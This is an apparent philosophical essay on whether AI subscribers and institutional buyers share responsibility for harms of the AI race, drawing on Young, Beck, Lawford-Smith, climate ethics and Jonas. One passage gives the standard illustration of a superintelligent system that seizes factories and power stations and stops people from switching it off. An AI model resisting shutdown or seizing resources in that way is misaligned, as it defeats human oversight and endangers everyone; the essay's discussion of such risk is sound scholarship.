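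The action closest to what Young had in mind may be a small offshoot of QuitGPT at the University of Edinburgh, where one person collected 500 signatures urging the university to cancel an AI contract worth more than $1 million a year. The contract is worth at least $2,000 a year per signatory, more than eight times the annual cost of a $20-a-month subscription. The organisers reported no decision by the university. If it cancelled and signed with another frontier developer, the substitution problem would return. The petitioners could avoid much of that problem by asking the university to set safety and labour standards for whichever supplier it chose, and to publish them so that other universities could adopt them.

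## Can a buyer who does nothing be blamed?

QuitGPT claimed 4 million supporters in June, by a generous count. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying users, so most AI buyers have presumably joined no campaign about the industry. Young discussed people like them in a passage quoted in *Structural Injustice and the Emotions* (Smyth, 2021). She thought we should not blame anyone for contributing to a structural injustice, or for trying and failing to correct it. But people "can and should be criticized" for doing nothing, doing too little, or acting in ways that do not work or make matters worse.

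### A duty that expires

In her foreword to Young's book, Nussbaum objected that this position is unstable. Suppose a hospital's purchasing manager ought to ask for safety terms before an AI contract renews in December, and she doesn't. Nussbaum would say that the manager is now guilty of not having done what she should have, and that this follows "quite simply from the logic of ought". On Young's view, the manager has a new responsibility for the next contract but bears no guilt over the last one.

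Barry and Ferracioli make three related complaints in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*. They find Young's view inconsistent over time, because it gives people weighty reasons to act now but no weightier reasons later if they fail to. The view also seems unfair to them, since a country that has wasted its money on bad economic policies and its army could tell more prudent countries to pay more towards better working conditions, simply because they can now afford it. Finally, they think the view gives people a poor incentive, because someone who could easily help today has less reason to do so if she knows that nobody will hold her neglect against her.

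Smyth defends Young against the charge of inconsistency. "Tomorrow is Sunday" is true on Saturday and false on Sunday, and nobody finds that contradictory. Young's idea of responsibility may work like the word "tomorrow" and refer only to what is still ahead. This resolves the logical point but not the other two complaints, since a hospital that never has to answer for its neglect can still leave the work to others.

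Smyth rejects Young's model because he thinks people could not live by it. He argues that someone who feels moved by compassion to help Sandy, the mother facing homelessness, will later feel guilty or ashamed if she did nothing, because her compassion and her guilt or shame both reflect what she values. He cites research in which nurses prone to guilt over their patients' suffering were more vulnerable to burnout, but he found no direct test of his claim.

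Smyth's other evidence is a list of four excuses that Young compiled. AI buyers could use them all: that the race is a force nobody can resist, that their own payments have no effect, that the people around them have first claim on their time, and that changing the industry is somebody else's job. Smyth thinks people make such excuses to suppress guilt. Some surely do, though others may only want to end an awkward conversation.

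He also denies that there is any social or psychological difference between criticising people and blaming them. That goes too far, since a driving instructor can criticise a learner's turn without resenting her for it. But the two are hard to separate when the failing is moral and the person knew better. If the purchasing manager knew about the risks and had six months to raise them but never did, being told that her colleagues were only criticising her would be little comfort.

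### Beck's alternative to the two models

Beck offers a simpler answer to Nussbaum's objection, and it keeps the most persuasive part of Young's view. He agrees with Young that nobody deserves blame merely for being connected to an injustice, because such connections are almost impossible to avoid. But he thinks people can deserve blame for how they respond. There are many ways to work for change, so it is normally unreasonable to blame someone for not doing a particular thing, such as signing a certain petition. It can be reasonable to blame her for doing nothing, or not enough. On this view, a student is not at fault for subscribing to an AI product, but she may be at fault in ten years if she has understood the problem and ignored it.

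Young had claimed support from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who held that guilt is always personal, whereas citizens share responsibility for what their state does. Beck thinks Young misread her. Arendt wrote "Where all are guilty, nobody is" to attack the idea that all Germans were guilty of Nazi crimes, which she thought shielded those who had actually done something. She also believed people could wrongly refuse their political responsibility, though she accepted complete powerlessness as an excuse. That would excuse an AI subscriber in a country that jails campaigners, but not a subscriber who is free to vote and protest.

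Beck also argues that Young drew the line between her two models in the wrong place, since none of her five features separates them cleanly. Legal liability can have features that Young assigns to the social connection model. A court that tries a malnourished person for stealing food ought to consider the background conditions. Parents who together neglect their children share liability for the harm. The law also forbids future harms as well as punishing past ones.

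He therefore distinguishes two forms of responsibility. Interactional responsibility concerns how people and organisations treat others directly, within the existing rules. Structural responsibility concerns changing those rules and the conditions behind them. Both forms apply to past conduct as well as future action, and failing in either can deserve blame. One act can sometimes serve both, such as donating to a charity that shelters homeless people and campaigns for affordable housing.

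A hospital that uses AI to write to its patients has an interactional responsibility to check the letters. If it also has a structural responsibility to press for independent testing of AI models, checking the letters carefully does not fulfill that second responsibility. Beck adds that taking structural responsibility requires intending to change the structure, so someone who cancels a subscription only to save money has not taken it, even if the lost fee happens to help. For companies, he thinks the most important part is not sabotaging good laws. By that standard, a business that buys AI should find out whether its trade association is lobbying against safety rules in its name.

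Young also had practical reasons for avoiding blame, because it makes people defensive. Beck accepts that softer language may suit people who have just learned of their connection to an injustice. But he thinks that most people now know about sweatshops and climate change, and that indifference is the bigger obstacle. He calls the choice of language an empirical matter. A union could test it by sending each member one of two letters at random. Both would ask for help with a campaign on AI, but one would also reproach members for past inaction. The union could then count how many people from each group turn up.

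### Is buying itself a form of complicity?

Some philosophers think taking part is less innocent than Young and Beck suppose. Aragon and Jaggar (2018) build on Young's model in *Agency, complicity, and the responsibility to resist structural injustice*. They think she showed that people are connected to injustices but didn't explain why a connection creates a responsibility, which they explain through "structural complicity". People are structurally complicit when they act in ways that reinforce the unjust structures they take part in, whatever they intend.

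Aragon and Jaggar give the example of migrants employed as domestic workers. A woman who hires a housekeeper from abroad may pay her fairly and give her flexible hours, but this does not change the visa rules in some countries that tie a worker's right to stay to a single employer. Nor do the rules change if she stops hiring housekeepers to avoid complicity. Aragon and Jaggar conclude that she has to work with others to change the industry. They count the housekeeper as complicit too, because she helps to keep the industry going.

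Structural complicity works largely through habit, so it describes the spread of AI well. If one design studio uses AI to answer its clients within an hour, clients begin to expect the same from other studios, and soon a designer who works without AI looks slow. This can happen without anyone intending it. The idea also covers free users, who help create these expectations without paying.

Aragon and Jaggar's account of complicity is less useful as an account of blame. They say that complicity leaves people morally tainted, but they share Young's reluctance to blame them. Someone who hears that she is tainted may not notice the difference between that and being blamed. Complicity also taints both a buyer who campaigns every week and one who has never thought about the matter, so we cannot use it to tell which of them has failed.

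The philosopher Lawford-Smith reaches a harsher conclusion in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, arguing that consumers are complicit in labour injustice and can be morally responsible for it. She still considers companies the main wrongdoers. In her view, consumers as a whole are an unorganised crowd that cannot make decisions as a group, and most do not plan production with the companies, except for a few very influential customers, such as buyers of haute couture. A government that negotiates with a developer over what the developer's AI model may do could fall under the same exception.

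Her argument relies partly on the chance that a purchase triggers a new order. If that chance is 1 in 100, she reasons, a consumer can expect to have triggered one order after 100 purchases. This reasoning applies poorly to AI. If a developer adds computing power in steps of $1 billion, as in the earlier example, someone who pays $240 a year for fifty years has only about a 1 in 83,000 chance of triggering a step.

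Lawford-Smith also argues that consumers can connive in an injustice, which means deliberately overlooking it. This argument applies much better to AI. A company that knows how poorly data annotators live and renews its contract without comment shows the developer that it will tolerate the way annotators are treated. She allows that a purchase might not send this message if the consumer sanctioned the company in some other way. Whether an AI buyer deserves blame may therefore depend partly on what else the buyer does. For example, a university that pays for AI while publicly demanding better wages for annotators is hardly overlooking their treatment.

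Lawford-Smith holds that the degree of blame also depends on how bad the wrong is, how much the consumer contributes to it, and how far the consumer shares the wrongdoer's purposes. AI buyers may be more blameworthy than clothes shoppers on the last count. A shopper would be just as happy with a shirt from a decent factory, but a buyer who always wants the newest model shares the developer's wish to produce it quickly. Still, few buyers want developers to cut safety tests short.

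### What should a buyer know?

On Lawford-Smith's account, a consumer has an excuse if she neither knew nor should have known that the company was doing wrong or that her purchase would contribute. Lawford-Smith suspects that buyers of chocolate or coffee are more often complicit than buyers of electronics, even if the electronics involve worse injustices, because the facts about chocolate and coffee are better known. Data work falls in between. Anyone who reads the news could have learned that some annotators work in bad conditions, but a subscriber cannot easily find out who labelled the data for the model she uses.

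The dangers of the race are harder to know because experts disagree. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction is a judgement, not a measurement, and Gary Marcus, though he calls for a boycott, does not expect extinction. A subscriber cannot tell which of them is right. But Hubinger works for Anthropic and has no obvious commercial reason to frighten its customers. A buyer who has heard a developer's own employee give such a warning in public can no longer claim that she had no reason to worry.

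Hubinger's point that Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence applies more to future models than to the one a buyer uses today. The buyer may therefore have a good excuse for using today's model but a weaker one for helping to pay for future ones.

Lawford-Smith points out that companies work hard to hide unjust production practices from consumers. If an AI developer hides something from the public, nobody can reasonably blame a buyer for not knowing it.

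How much a buyer should find out depends on what she spends and who can do the work. If buyers put one-thousandth of their annual payment towards checking, a subscriber paying $240 a year would have 24 cents and a hospital group with a $2 million contract would have $2,000. It is enough for the subscriber to know that serious people consider the race dangerous and that some data workers are badly off. The hospital group can pay a specialist for a day or so to read the developer's published safety framework and list the questions it leaves open. The group can then put those questions to the developer and offer to keep the answers confidential. If the developer refuses, the group at least knows it is buying without the answers.

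An organisation can also be ignorant because it never asked anyone to find out. If one employee reads about annotators in their own time and another signs the contract, the company may truthfully say that the person who signed did not know. That should do little to excuse the company, because it decides what its purchasing staff must look into.

Not knowing how dangerous AI models are is a better excuse for buying AI than for failing to join a campaign about it. Much of what a campaign would ask for, such as outside testing and prompt reports of incidents, is a way to find out how dangerous the models are, and people can ask for that without already knowing the size of the risk.

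### No alternative, or none at a reasonable cost

Lawford-Smith does not accept the convenience of a nearby shop as an excuse, because people can order clothes made without sweatshop labour online. She is more sympathetic when every product on the market involves injustice. A consumer could still go without, but her choice is less free. Anyone who needs a frontier model is in this position, because every company that sells one is taking part in the AI race. But many buyers do not need one. An employee who has to use the model her employer licenses has a good excuse, but the employer may be able to use a smaller model for half its tasks or sign a shorter contract.

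The lack of a better product does not excuse anyone from political action. If anything, it makes such action more important, because no customer can create a safer market alone.

Hardship can excuse both buying AI and failing to act, but the hardship involved is different. Giving up AI might lose a programmer her job, while writing to her union about it would take her an hour. Barry and Ferracioli's *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* describes a version of liability in which people may escape responsibility if they could not help, or learn how to help, without great sacrifice. An hour is hardly a great sacrifice, but spending every evening on a campaign might be, particularly for someone with small children or two jobs.

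Lawford-Smith gives two examples of people with a good excuse for buying sweatshop clothes. One is too poor to pay more without neglecting other obligations, and the other puts all her effort into fighting climate change. There is a limit to what anyone can be morally required to do, and the climate campaigner has already reached it. If she also pays for AI and does nothing about the industry, she is not to blame for that either. Strangers can therefore rarely tell whether a particular subscriber deserves blame, because they would have to know what else she does with her time, and she is in a better position to judge herself.

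A purchasing department has a much weaker claim to this excuse. It cannot say that climate activism leaves it no time to ask a supplier three questions, because asking them is part of its ordinary work. It may have good reasons to buy AI, and the developer may turn down every request. But if its staff knew of the warnings, had months before the renewal and never raised the matter with the developer or with other buyers, they cannot say that they didn't know or that acting would have been too much work.

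## Does the model fit a catastrophe that has not happened?

Some developers warn of a catastrophe that may never happen, and Young's model may not cover it. If the model does not, a buyer who ignores the warnings may still be neglecting a duty, but not the one Young described. Young never discussed such a case, and Buddeberg touches on it only briefly, so applying the model to it goes beyond what either wrote.

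### Two harms of equal expected size

Suppose that exhaust from the gas turbines that power data centres kills 1,000 people a year for a century, or 100,000 in total. Now suppose instead that the turbines are clean, but releasing one AI model carries a 1% chance of killing 10 million people at once. The expected number of deaths is also 100,000, so someone who cared only about that number would try equally hard to prevent either.

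The turbine exhaust does distributive harm, because it kills people who live nearby while customers elsewhere enjoy the product. The release threatens catastrophic harm. The five features of Young's model fit the exhaust well but the release unevenly.

| Feature of Young's model | Exhaust that kills 1,000 people a year | A release with a 1% chance of killing 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Does not isolate culprits | Fits, because many companies and customers keep the turbines running | Fits in part, because many people pay for the model but only a few decide to release it |
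| Judges background conditions | Fits, because companies normally build where land is cheap and neighbours are poor | Fits, because the market normally rewards whoever releases first |
| Looks forward | Fits throughout the century | Fits until the release, and perhaps not afterwards |
| Treats responsibility as shared | Fits | Fits if people can share responsibility for a risk |
| Requires collective action | Fits | Fits in part, because one official or engineer might stop the release |

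After ten years of exhaust, 10,000 people have died and campaigners can name them. A reform then can still save 90,000 others, whereas a reform a year after the release may save nobody. If the exhaust reform only halves the deaths, the drop will be visible in the statistics. Someone who halves the risk of the release, from 1% to 0.5%, will probably never find out whether it helped, because a release is unlikely either way.

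Young may have been too strict about collective action even in ordinary cases. In a chapter of Browne and McKeown's book, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff calls the claim that people can meet their responsibility only by joining with others "surprisingly assertive". He mentions publishing satirical cartoons, running a social media campaign alone, and the foot-dragging and sabotage that the political scientist James C. Scott called weapons of the weak. Shortly before a dangerous release, an engineer might achieve more by dragging her feet than a thousand subscribers would by signing a petition.

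### Reasons to doubt the fit

By Young's definition, structural injustice exists only when the same processes that threaten some people also give others power or opportunity. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill developers, subscribers and data annotators alike. Wolff points out that, read strictly, the definition implies that people who remain rich or powerful cannot suffer structural injustice. He would rather treat it as one sufficient condition for structural injustice. But he also thinks that a social structure can do harm without injustice. For example, if every household in a town burned fallen wood that it had gathered in the forest, everyone would breathe the smoke and nobody would profit from it. Human extinction might likewise be terrible for everyone without being unfair to any particular group.

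Wolff would still give people a political responsibility to prevent the catastrophe, because he extends that responsibility to structural harms that are not injustices. This keeps the practical conclusion. But Young held that participants in a process owe one another justice, so without an injustice she would need another reason why AI buyers should act rather than anyone else who could help.

Young's model can also cover a sudden catastrophe, even though she assigned single events such as robberies and oil spills to the liability model. In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, where workers made clothes for international brands, collapsed in less than 90 seconds and killed 1,134 people. Deep cracks had appeared the day before, and workers had begged managers not to send them inside. Wolff treats the disaster as a case in which an oppressive social structure produced a defective building.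 But there were still other factories to make safe after Rana Plaza, whereas a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody to reform anything. The model can therefore apply to such a catastrophe only beforehand, when the process leading to it is under way but it has no victims yet.

This makes it hard to say what the injustice is. If the release harms nobody, as is 99% likely, an annotator can still produce her payslip as evidence of how the industry treated her, but someone who was unknowingly in danger for a day has no comparable evidence. Imposing the risk on her may itself be the wrong, just as it is wrong to speed past a school even if no child steps into the road. But that explanation leads back to the liability model, which blames the person who took the risk, as we blame the driver.

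Liability also looks suitable because so few people make the decisive choices. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's contrast between nuclear weapons, which a handful of powerful actors control, and climate change, which results from small effects of everyone's choices. For AI, that handful could plausibly be frontier developers and governments. If a chief executive releases a model against the advice of her safety staff, investigators can identify the decision and who made it.

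Talk of structure can obscure this. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, notes that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. To him, the word "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Young did not mean it that way, since she kept the liability model for those who deserve blame. But a developer under investigation would still have good reason to prefer her vocabulary.

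Finally, discretion over which causes to take up seems out of place when there is a deadline. If a hospital's purchasing manager spends this year on the working conditions of the people who sew its uniforms, she can turn to AI next year, and the annotators will still need her help. But if a developer plans to release a dangerous model in March, next year may be too late. The problem is worse for a group than for one person, because when people choose their causes freely, too few may choose any one of them. With a continuing injustice, others can notice the shortage and step in, but a deadline may leave them no time.

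The deadline weakens a buyer's case for postponing. It does not oblige every buyer to drop everything else, because it does not make her any more effective and nobody knows when it falls. The manager could fairly leave the matter to colleagues who are already working on it, but not put it off until a contract renewal in three years.

### Who controls the danger?

Young's wording supports a broader reading of her theory. Her definition of structural injustice refers to a threat of domination or deprivation, and Wolff welcomes this because it allows vulnerability to count as structural injustice even if no harm follows. In her 2005 essay, Young also describes shared responsibility as covering "the risks of harmful outcomes". She is summarising Larry May, so the phrase is not strong evidence of her own view, but she adopts his distinction without objecting to that part.

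The threat must also be systematic, unlike a lightning strike. A catastrophe that resulted from the AI race would resemble Sandy's housing shortage because people can explain why the danger grows. A developer that tests for longer risks losing customers to one that tests for less time. The catastrophe would also resemble lightning, because there is no record of past cases to show how often it happens. Young's definition doesn't require a known frequency, so the causes probably matter more than the missing record.

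Even if a catastrophe threatens everyone, as the objection holds, people are unequal in other respects. A developer's shareholders gain far more from the AI race than a farmer in Malawi who has never used AI. Exposure may differ too. Extinction would kill everyone, but an engineered epidemic would probably kill more people in places with few hospitals. Control differs most. The founders of Anthropic hold just over half the votes on most shareholder matters, and American voters can elect a government that regulates the company. The farmer has neither kind of vote, although the company's mistakes might kill her.

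A person is dominated, in a common use of the word, when others have power over her and do not have to answer to her for how they use it. The farmer is arguably dominated in this sense today. Her complaint holds whether or not the catastrophe happens, and it meets the requirement that somebody else gain power from the same process. This complaint is the best reason for calling the danger a structural injustice. But a rich surgeon in Geneva could make much the same complaint, since he has no more say over American AI companies than she does.

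But domination explains only part of what is wrong. If people everywhere had a fair vote and chose to accept a 1% risk of 10 million deaths, the domination would end but the danger would be just as great. Someone concerned mainly about the deaths would still have reason to campaign against the release.

Under Young's model, potential victims should also act, just as garment workers should. An AI buyer is both a contributor and a potential victim, because she might die in the catastrophe that her payments help bring closer. Her own safety therefore gives her a reason to act, whereas shoppers could ignore sweatshops at no risk to themselves.

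A shared interest in survival gives rival developers and states a reason to stop the race, but they still need a way to cooperate. Wolff argues that unjust practices survive a kind of natural selection, because people in power change the practices that hurt them and leave alone those that hurt only others. By that reasoning, a danger to executives' own children should not last long. But he adds that the powerful can usually make changes if they coordinate with one another, which rival developers and states find hard. They would also have to give up large and immediate profits to avoid a danger that many of them consider unlikely.

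### What climate change can show

Climate change lies between the exhaust and the release. It already harms people, most of all the poor, but it may also cross thresholds beyond which some of the damage is irreversible. Young did not apply her model to climate change, but several later writers have, according to *Climate Change and the Politics of Responsibility* (Goodhart, 2022). One of them, Vogel, thinks the model maps onto climate change "easily".

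Sardo (2023) argues in *Responsibility for climate justice* that climate change involves a "triple inequality": poorer countries have emitted much less than rich ones, are more vulnerable to the effects, and have fewer resources to adapt. The people in most danger also have little say in the economic and political system that produces the emissions. In Sardo's view, people are responsible because they take part in that system and benefit from it. Sharing the costs of cutting emissions is necessary but not enough, and they should also act together to change the system.

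Much of this applies to AI. The farmer in Malawi has contributed almost nothing to the race, has no voice in it, and would probably have less protection than most people against an epidemic or a financial collapse. Sardo's account also shows why a danger to everyone can still be an injustice. Rising seas threaten Miami as well as Bangladesh, but political theorists still treat climate change as unjust.

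Causation is hard to prove in both cases. Chacón Aguirre (2023), in *Rethinking Responsibility in a Planetary Age*, recalls news reports that 26 people had died in one day in Madagascar, in what the outlets called the first famine caused by climate change. Scientists soon denied that anyone could attribute that famine to the climate. Chacón Aguirre thinks each person who contributes to global warming would still have to say what she is doing to challenge the system. According to Goodhart, Sardo thinks Young's approach has the advantage of not relying on causality at all.

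That goes further than Young did. She wrote that her model, like the liability model, refers to the causes of wrongs. It doesn't require tracing a harm to a particular person, but someone still has to show that the process as a whole produces the injustice. Climate scientists have done this for emissions. For AI, the claim that competition makes a catastrophe more likely rests on reasoning about incentives and on warnings from people inside the industry, which is much weaker evidence.

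Goodhart's deeper objection is that Young treats connection as a moral fact that settles who is responsible, so that activists only have to persuade people to accept it. He thinks people argue over responsibility and partly create it, and that power affects who wins. His example is "kayaktivism", protest in small boats. In July 2015, activists in kayaks and 13 others hanging from a bridge in Portland, Oregon, delayed an icebreaker for two days. Shell needed the ship for oil exploration in the Arctic. That September, Shell gave up exploring off Alaska. It cited economic reasons and denied that the protests had influenced it, though it also complained of unpredictable regulation. The protesters were trying both to stop the ship and to change what the public expects of an oil company.

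The objection is stronger for AI than for climate change because people have hardly begun to agree on who should answer for the risk of an AI catastrophe. Buyers who campaign could help decide that, rather than merely accept a share of responsibility that a theory has assigned to them. But Goodhart's view needs a separate standard for judging changes in what people mean by responsibility. An oil company that convinced everybody to blame motorists would also have changed that meaning, and we would want to say the change was for the worse.

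Other writers worry that a broad idea of responsibility protects the largest polluters. Chacón Aguirre cites Naomi Klein's point that saying we are "all in this together" may erase the responsibility of the 90 corporations that have done most to warm the planet. Jamieson (2015), in *Responsibility and Climate Change*, proposes "intervention-responsibility", which depends on what each agent can do, and thinks public discussion has greatly neglected firms. Bziuk (2025), in *Can business corporations be legally responsible for structural injustice?*, applies Young's model to Shell and suggests that courts could help citizens act on their political responsibilities.

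Small contributions add up differently in climate change and the AI race. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet whoever emits it, without any further decision, whereas an AI subscription adds to the danger only if people at a developer use the money to build something dangerous. Ord also notes that some level of climate catastrophe is certain and that the main uncertainty is how bad it will be, whereas the AI race may end without any catastrophe.

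Another question is whether the model can cover victims who are not yet born. Different policies lead different people to meet and have children. Someone born in 2150 can therefore hardly complain that an old policy made her worse off, because without it she would not exist. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Martinsen and Seibt, in *Climate Change and the Concept of Shared Ecological Responsibility*, extend Young's model to future generations and argue that it escapes the problem. Their argument may work for climate change, because people will be alive to suffer the damage, but if AI caused human extinction, there would be no later generations to suffer an injustice.

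The writing on climate change therefore gives good grounds for extending Young's model to dangers that are gradual, uncertain and partly in the future, but much weaker grounds for extending it to a single event that depends on a few people's decisions.

### Sudden harms with slow causes

How well the model fits AI depends on what kind of catastrophe one expects. Existential risks threaten human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls such a risk decisive if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event. In the usual example, an AI system far more intelligent than people has the harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips. It takes over factories and power stations to make more, stops anyone from switching it off, and finally uses up what people need to live.

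An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has destroyed trust in the news, surveillance has spread to democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems would end civilisation alone, but then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, false stories about the blackout turn them against each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

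The story is a thought experiment, and she attaches no probability to it. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks spread fast, but it is poor evidence that the world could not recover from one, because the world largely recovered from the pandemic.

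Young's model suits accumulative risk much better than decisive risk. Many companies, governments and customers contribute to each of the disruptions, which continue for years and hurt some groups more than others. Several are already distributive harms, so a buyer who works against surveillance or for people whose jobs AI replaces does some good even if the final collapse would never have come. Such work would do little about a decisive risk, since better pay for annotators, for example, would not make a superintelligent system safer. Kasirzadeh recommends central control for decisive risks, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, and for accumulative risks a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do.

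But a sudden event can have causes that build up slowly. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) objects to sorting AI risks into misuse, in which someone intends harm, and accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, because both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. The paper adds a structural perspective, which involves examining how incentives and competition made the harm likely. It compares this to asking why a slope became so steep, instead of what set off the avalanche.

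In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors'. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. Competition and worry about jobs contributed to the crash over the months before it happened.

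Young's model suits structural risk, whether the harm arrives slowly or all at once. Suppose a developer skips a month of tests on its new AI system because a rival is about to release a stronger one, and the system kills 10 million people. Kasirzadeh's categories would put this close to the decisive end. But customers who rewarded the newest system helped create the pressure to skip the tests, and they could have helped to change that beforehand. If a developer with no competitors had made an honest mistake, or a terrorist had stolen the system, customer demand would have contributed much less to the deaths, and Young's model would have little bearing on buyers in particular.

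This also weakens the argument that liability is enough because only a few people make the decisions. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the risk in many situations would stay much the same if one agent behaved differently. If a court removed the executive who skipped the tests, her successor would face the same rival, so somebody also has to change the competition. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think this often requires coordinated rules, and they cite the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles as examples of states agreeing on such rules.

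*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that structural risk overlaps with accidents and misuse, and that its boundaries are vague because almost every harm has some structural cause. A structural risk is also not necessarily a structural injustice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask how bad outcomes can happen without anyone intending them, but they do not ask who gains power over whom. Applying Young's definition to such a risk requires adding the argument about domination.

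### The arms race and Hans Jonas

Buddeberg compares military AI to the nuclear arms race, which gives some idea of such a danger when states are the main competitors. She fears that AI weapons pose existential threats and sees no guarantee that they are in the right hands. The comparison also shows why it is difficult to sort dangers into sudden and gradual. A nuclear war could begin suddenly, but governments spent decades building the weapons that make it possible. Kasirzadeh herself uses the growth of nuclear arsenals as an example of a risk that accumulates.

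Ordinary people paid for those arsenals through their taxes and had no choice about it except as voters. AI buyers mostly pay by choice and can attach conditions, which gives them a means of influence that Cold War taxpayers lacked. This influence is weakest where governments pay for military AI themselves.

Buddeberg also turns to Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-born philosopher who wrote about responsibility for the future in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). According to Chacón Aguirre, Jonas thought technology had changed the nature of human action, because people could now destroy the conditions for life on Earth. He therefore thought ethics needed a new principle, which is to act only in ways that allow genuine human life to continue. This principle includes a duty to find out what our way of life does to others.

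For Jonas, the original example of responsibility is a parent with a newborn child. The child's helplessness is enough to make the parent responsible, even though the parent has not wronged the child and gets nothing in exchange for caring for it. When Young explained why her model is forward-looking, she cited pages of his book that include his discussion of parents.

Jonas adds a kind of duty that Young's theory lacks, one that does not depend on a shared process, such as a parent's duty to a newborn. On Young's view, it is unclear what justice an AI buyer could owe someone born in 2150, who takes no part in today's processes. Jonas's principle also covers extinction directly, because it requires that people exist in the future as well as that we treat them fairly. German law has moved some way in his direction. The constitution has included responsibility for future generations since 1994,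 and in 2021 the constitutional court ruled against a law because it would have violated a right to a future in accordance with human dignity.

Critics doubt that the mere existence of a helpless child proves anyone has a duty, and they doubt even more that the argument extends to all living things. Jonas's politics cause more concern, because he was willing to consider "politically imposed social discipline" and even noble lies to make people comply. This led to accusations that he favoured an ecological dictatorship. A government could abuse the fear of AI in the same way, for instance by exaggerating the danger to justify monitoring everyone's computer use. Young's insistence on open persuasion helps protect against this.

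Buddeberg adopts Jonas's advice to let fear guide us more than hope when dealing with powerful technology. She would use law to slow the development of AI so that people do not lose control over it. The advice helps a buyer who has heard many promises about a product and few warnings. It helps less when people's fears conflict. A general who fears an enemy's AI weapons and a scientist who fears any such weapons may both be following the advice, but they will disagree about whether to slow down.

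### Consent, precaution and liability

Other theories can explain a duty to prevent catastrophe without appealing to structural injustice. For example, some philosophers hold that it is wrong to expose people to a serious risk without their consent. A subscriber can accept the dangers of AI only for herself, not for a farmer in Malawi.

A subscriber's part in the risk may not be trivial. Suppose that one year's customer spending at OpenAI and Anthropic pays for a release that has a 1% chance of killing 10 million people. A $240 subscription is about one part in 450 million of that spending. If each dollar carried an equal part of the risk, the subscription would account for about 0.0002 expected deaths, the equivalent of a 1 in 4,500 chance of killing one stranger. These risk figures are hypothetical, and the buffers that Budolfson describes could make her real effect much smaller. But even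 a tiny share of a catastrophic risk can be large enough that a person ought to consider it.

A strict rule of consent would forbid almost everything, including driving, because every driver puts strangers at risk. A more reasonable version permits risks that belong to a practice with fair rules and benefits for everybody. Traffic comes close to this because it has driving tests, speed limits and compulsory insurance, but the AI race does not yet, and some of the people it endangers gain very little from it. Under this version, a buyer should stop paying for frontier development until a public authority that answers to the people at risk has approved it. Young's model lets the buyer keep buying while campaigning for better rules.

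This limit is demanding, and it is hard to say when a buyer would have met its conditions. No existing authority answers to everyone on Earth. The American government could approve a release, but it could not consent on behalf of people in Malawi. And if each person had a veto, one refusal could keep a useful medicine from everyone else. In practice, the principle of consent supports shared democratic control over AI, which a follower of Young could also demand. The principle adds a reason for personal restraint until that control exists.

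Kasirzadeh describes the precautionary principle, which owes some of its popularity to Jonas, as the idea that a lack of full scientific certainty about a possible catastrophe should not prevent people from taking protective measures. Under stronger versions, anyone who wants to go ahead must show that doing so is safe. A hospital that followed such a version would keep last year's AI model until independent testers had examined the new one. Young would tell the hospital to inform itself and work with others, but her model has no rule about who must prove what before a purchase.

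Waiting would do little to protect the world from a model that has already been released. It would work mainly by making it less profitable to be first, and only if many buyers waited. Delay can also do harm. Patients may die if a hospital puts off buying a better tool for finding tumours, though putting off an upgrade to its appointment-booking software would matter very little. The case for precaution is therefore strongest when a model could do irreversible harm and waiting would matter little, which is true of much of companies' use of frontier models.

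Liability could also do more than Young allowed if the law established it before anything went wrong. Buddeberg mentions a European debate over whether to regulate AI in advance or rely more on liability afterwards. The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Liability afterwards would come too late for a catastrophe. Damages of $1 million per death would total $10 trillion for 10 million deaths, nearly seven times what Anthropic was worth when it went public. If nobody survived, there would be no one to sue or pay.

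A government could instead charge developers for the risk as they create it, or make them buy insurance. Customers would then bear part of the cost through higher prices, which under Young's model they have no obligation to do. A 1% chance of a $10 trillion loss has an expected cost of $100 billion, or $1 billion a year if spread evenly over a century. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers shared that in proportion to their spending, it would add about $2.20 to a $240 subscription. If the whole risk fell in a single year, it would add about $220. No insurer could pay out $10 trillion, so the government would probably have to collect the money as a tax and set the rate to encourage caution.

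Such a charge could partly solve the problem of customers who leave one frontier developer for another. If developers with safer models paid less, they could lower their prices, and even buyers who cared only about price would reward caution. The weakness is that the charge would depend on a disputed estimate of the risk. A regulator who thought the chance of a catastrophe was one in a million would set a charge too small to notice, while one who shared Hubinger's fears might set it high enough to stop frontier development. Buyers cannot settle that disagreement, but they can press developers to give outside researchers the access they need to narrow it.
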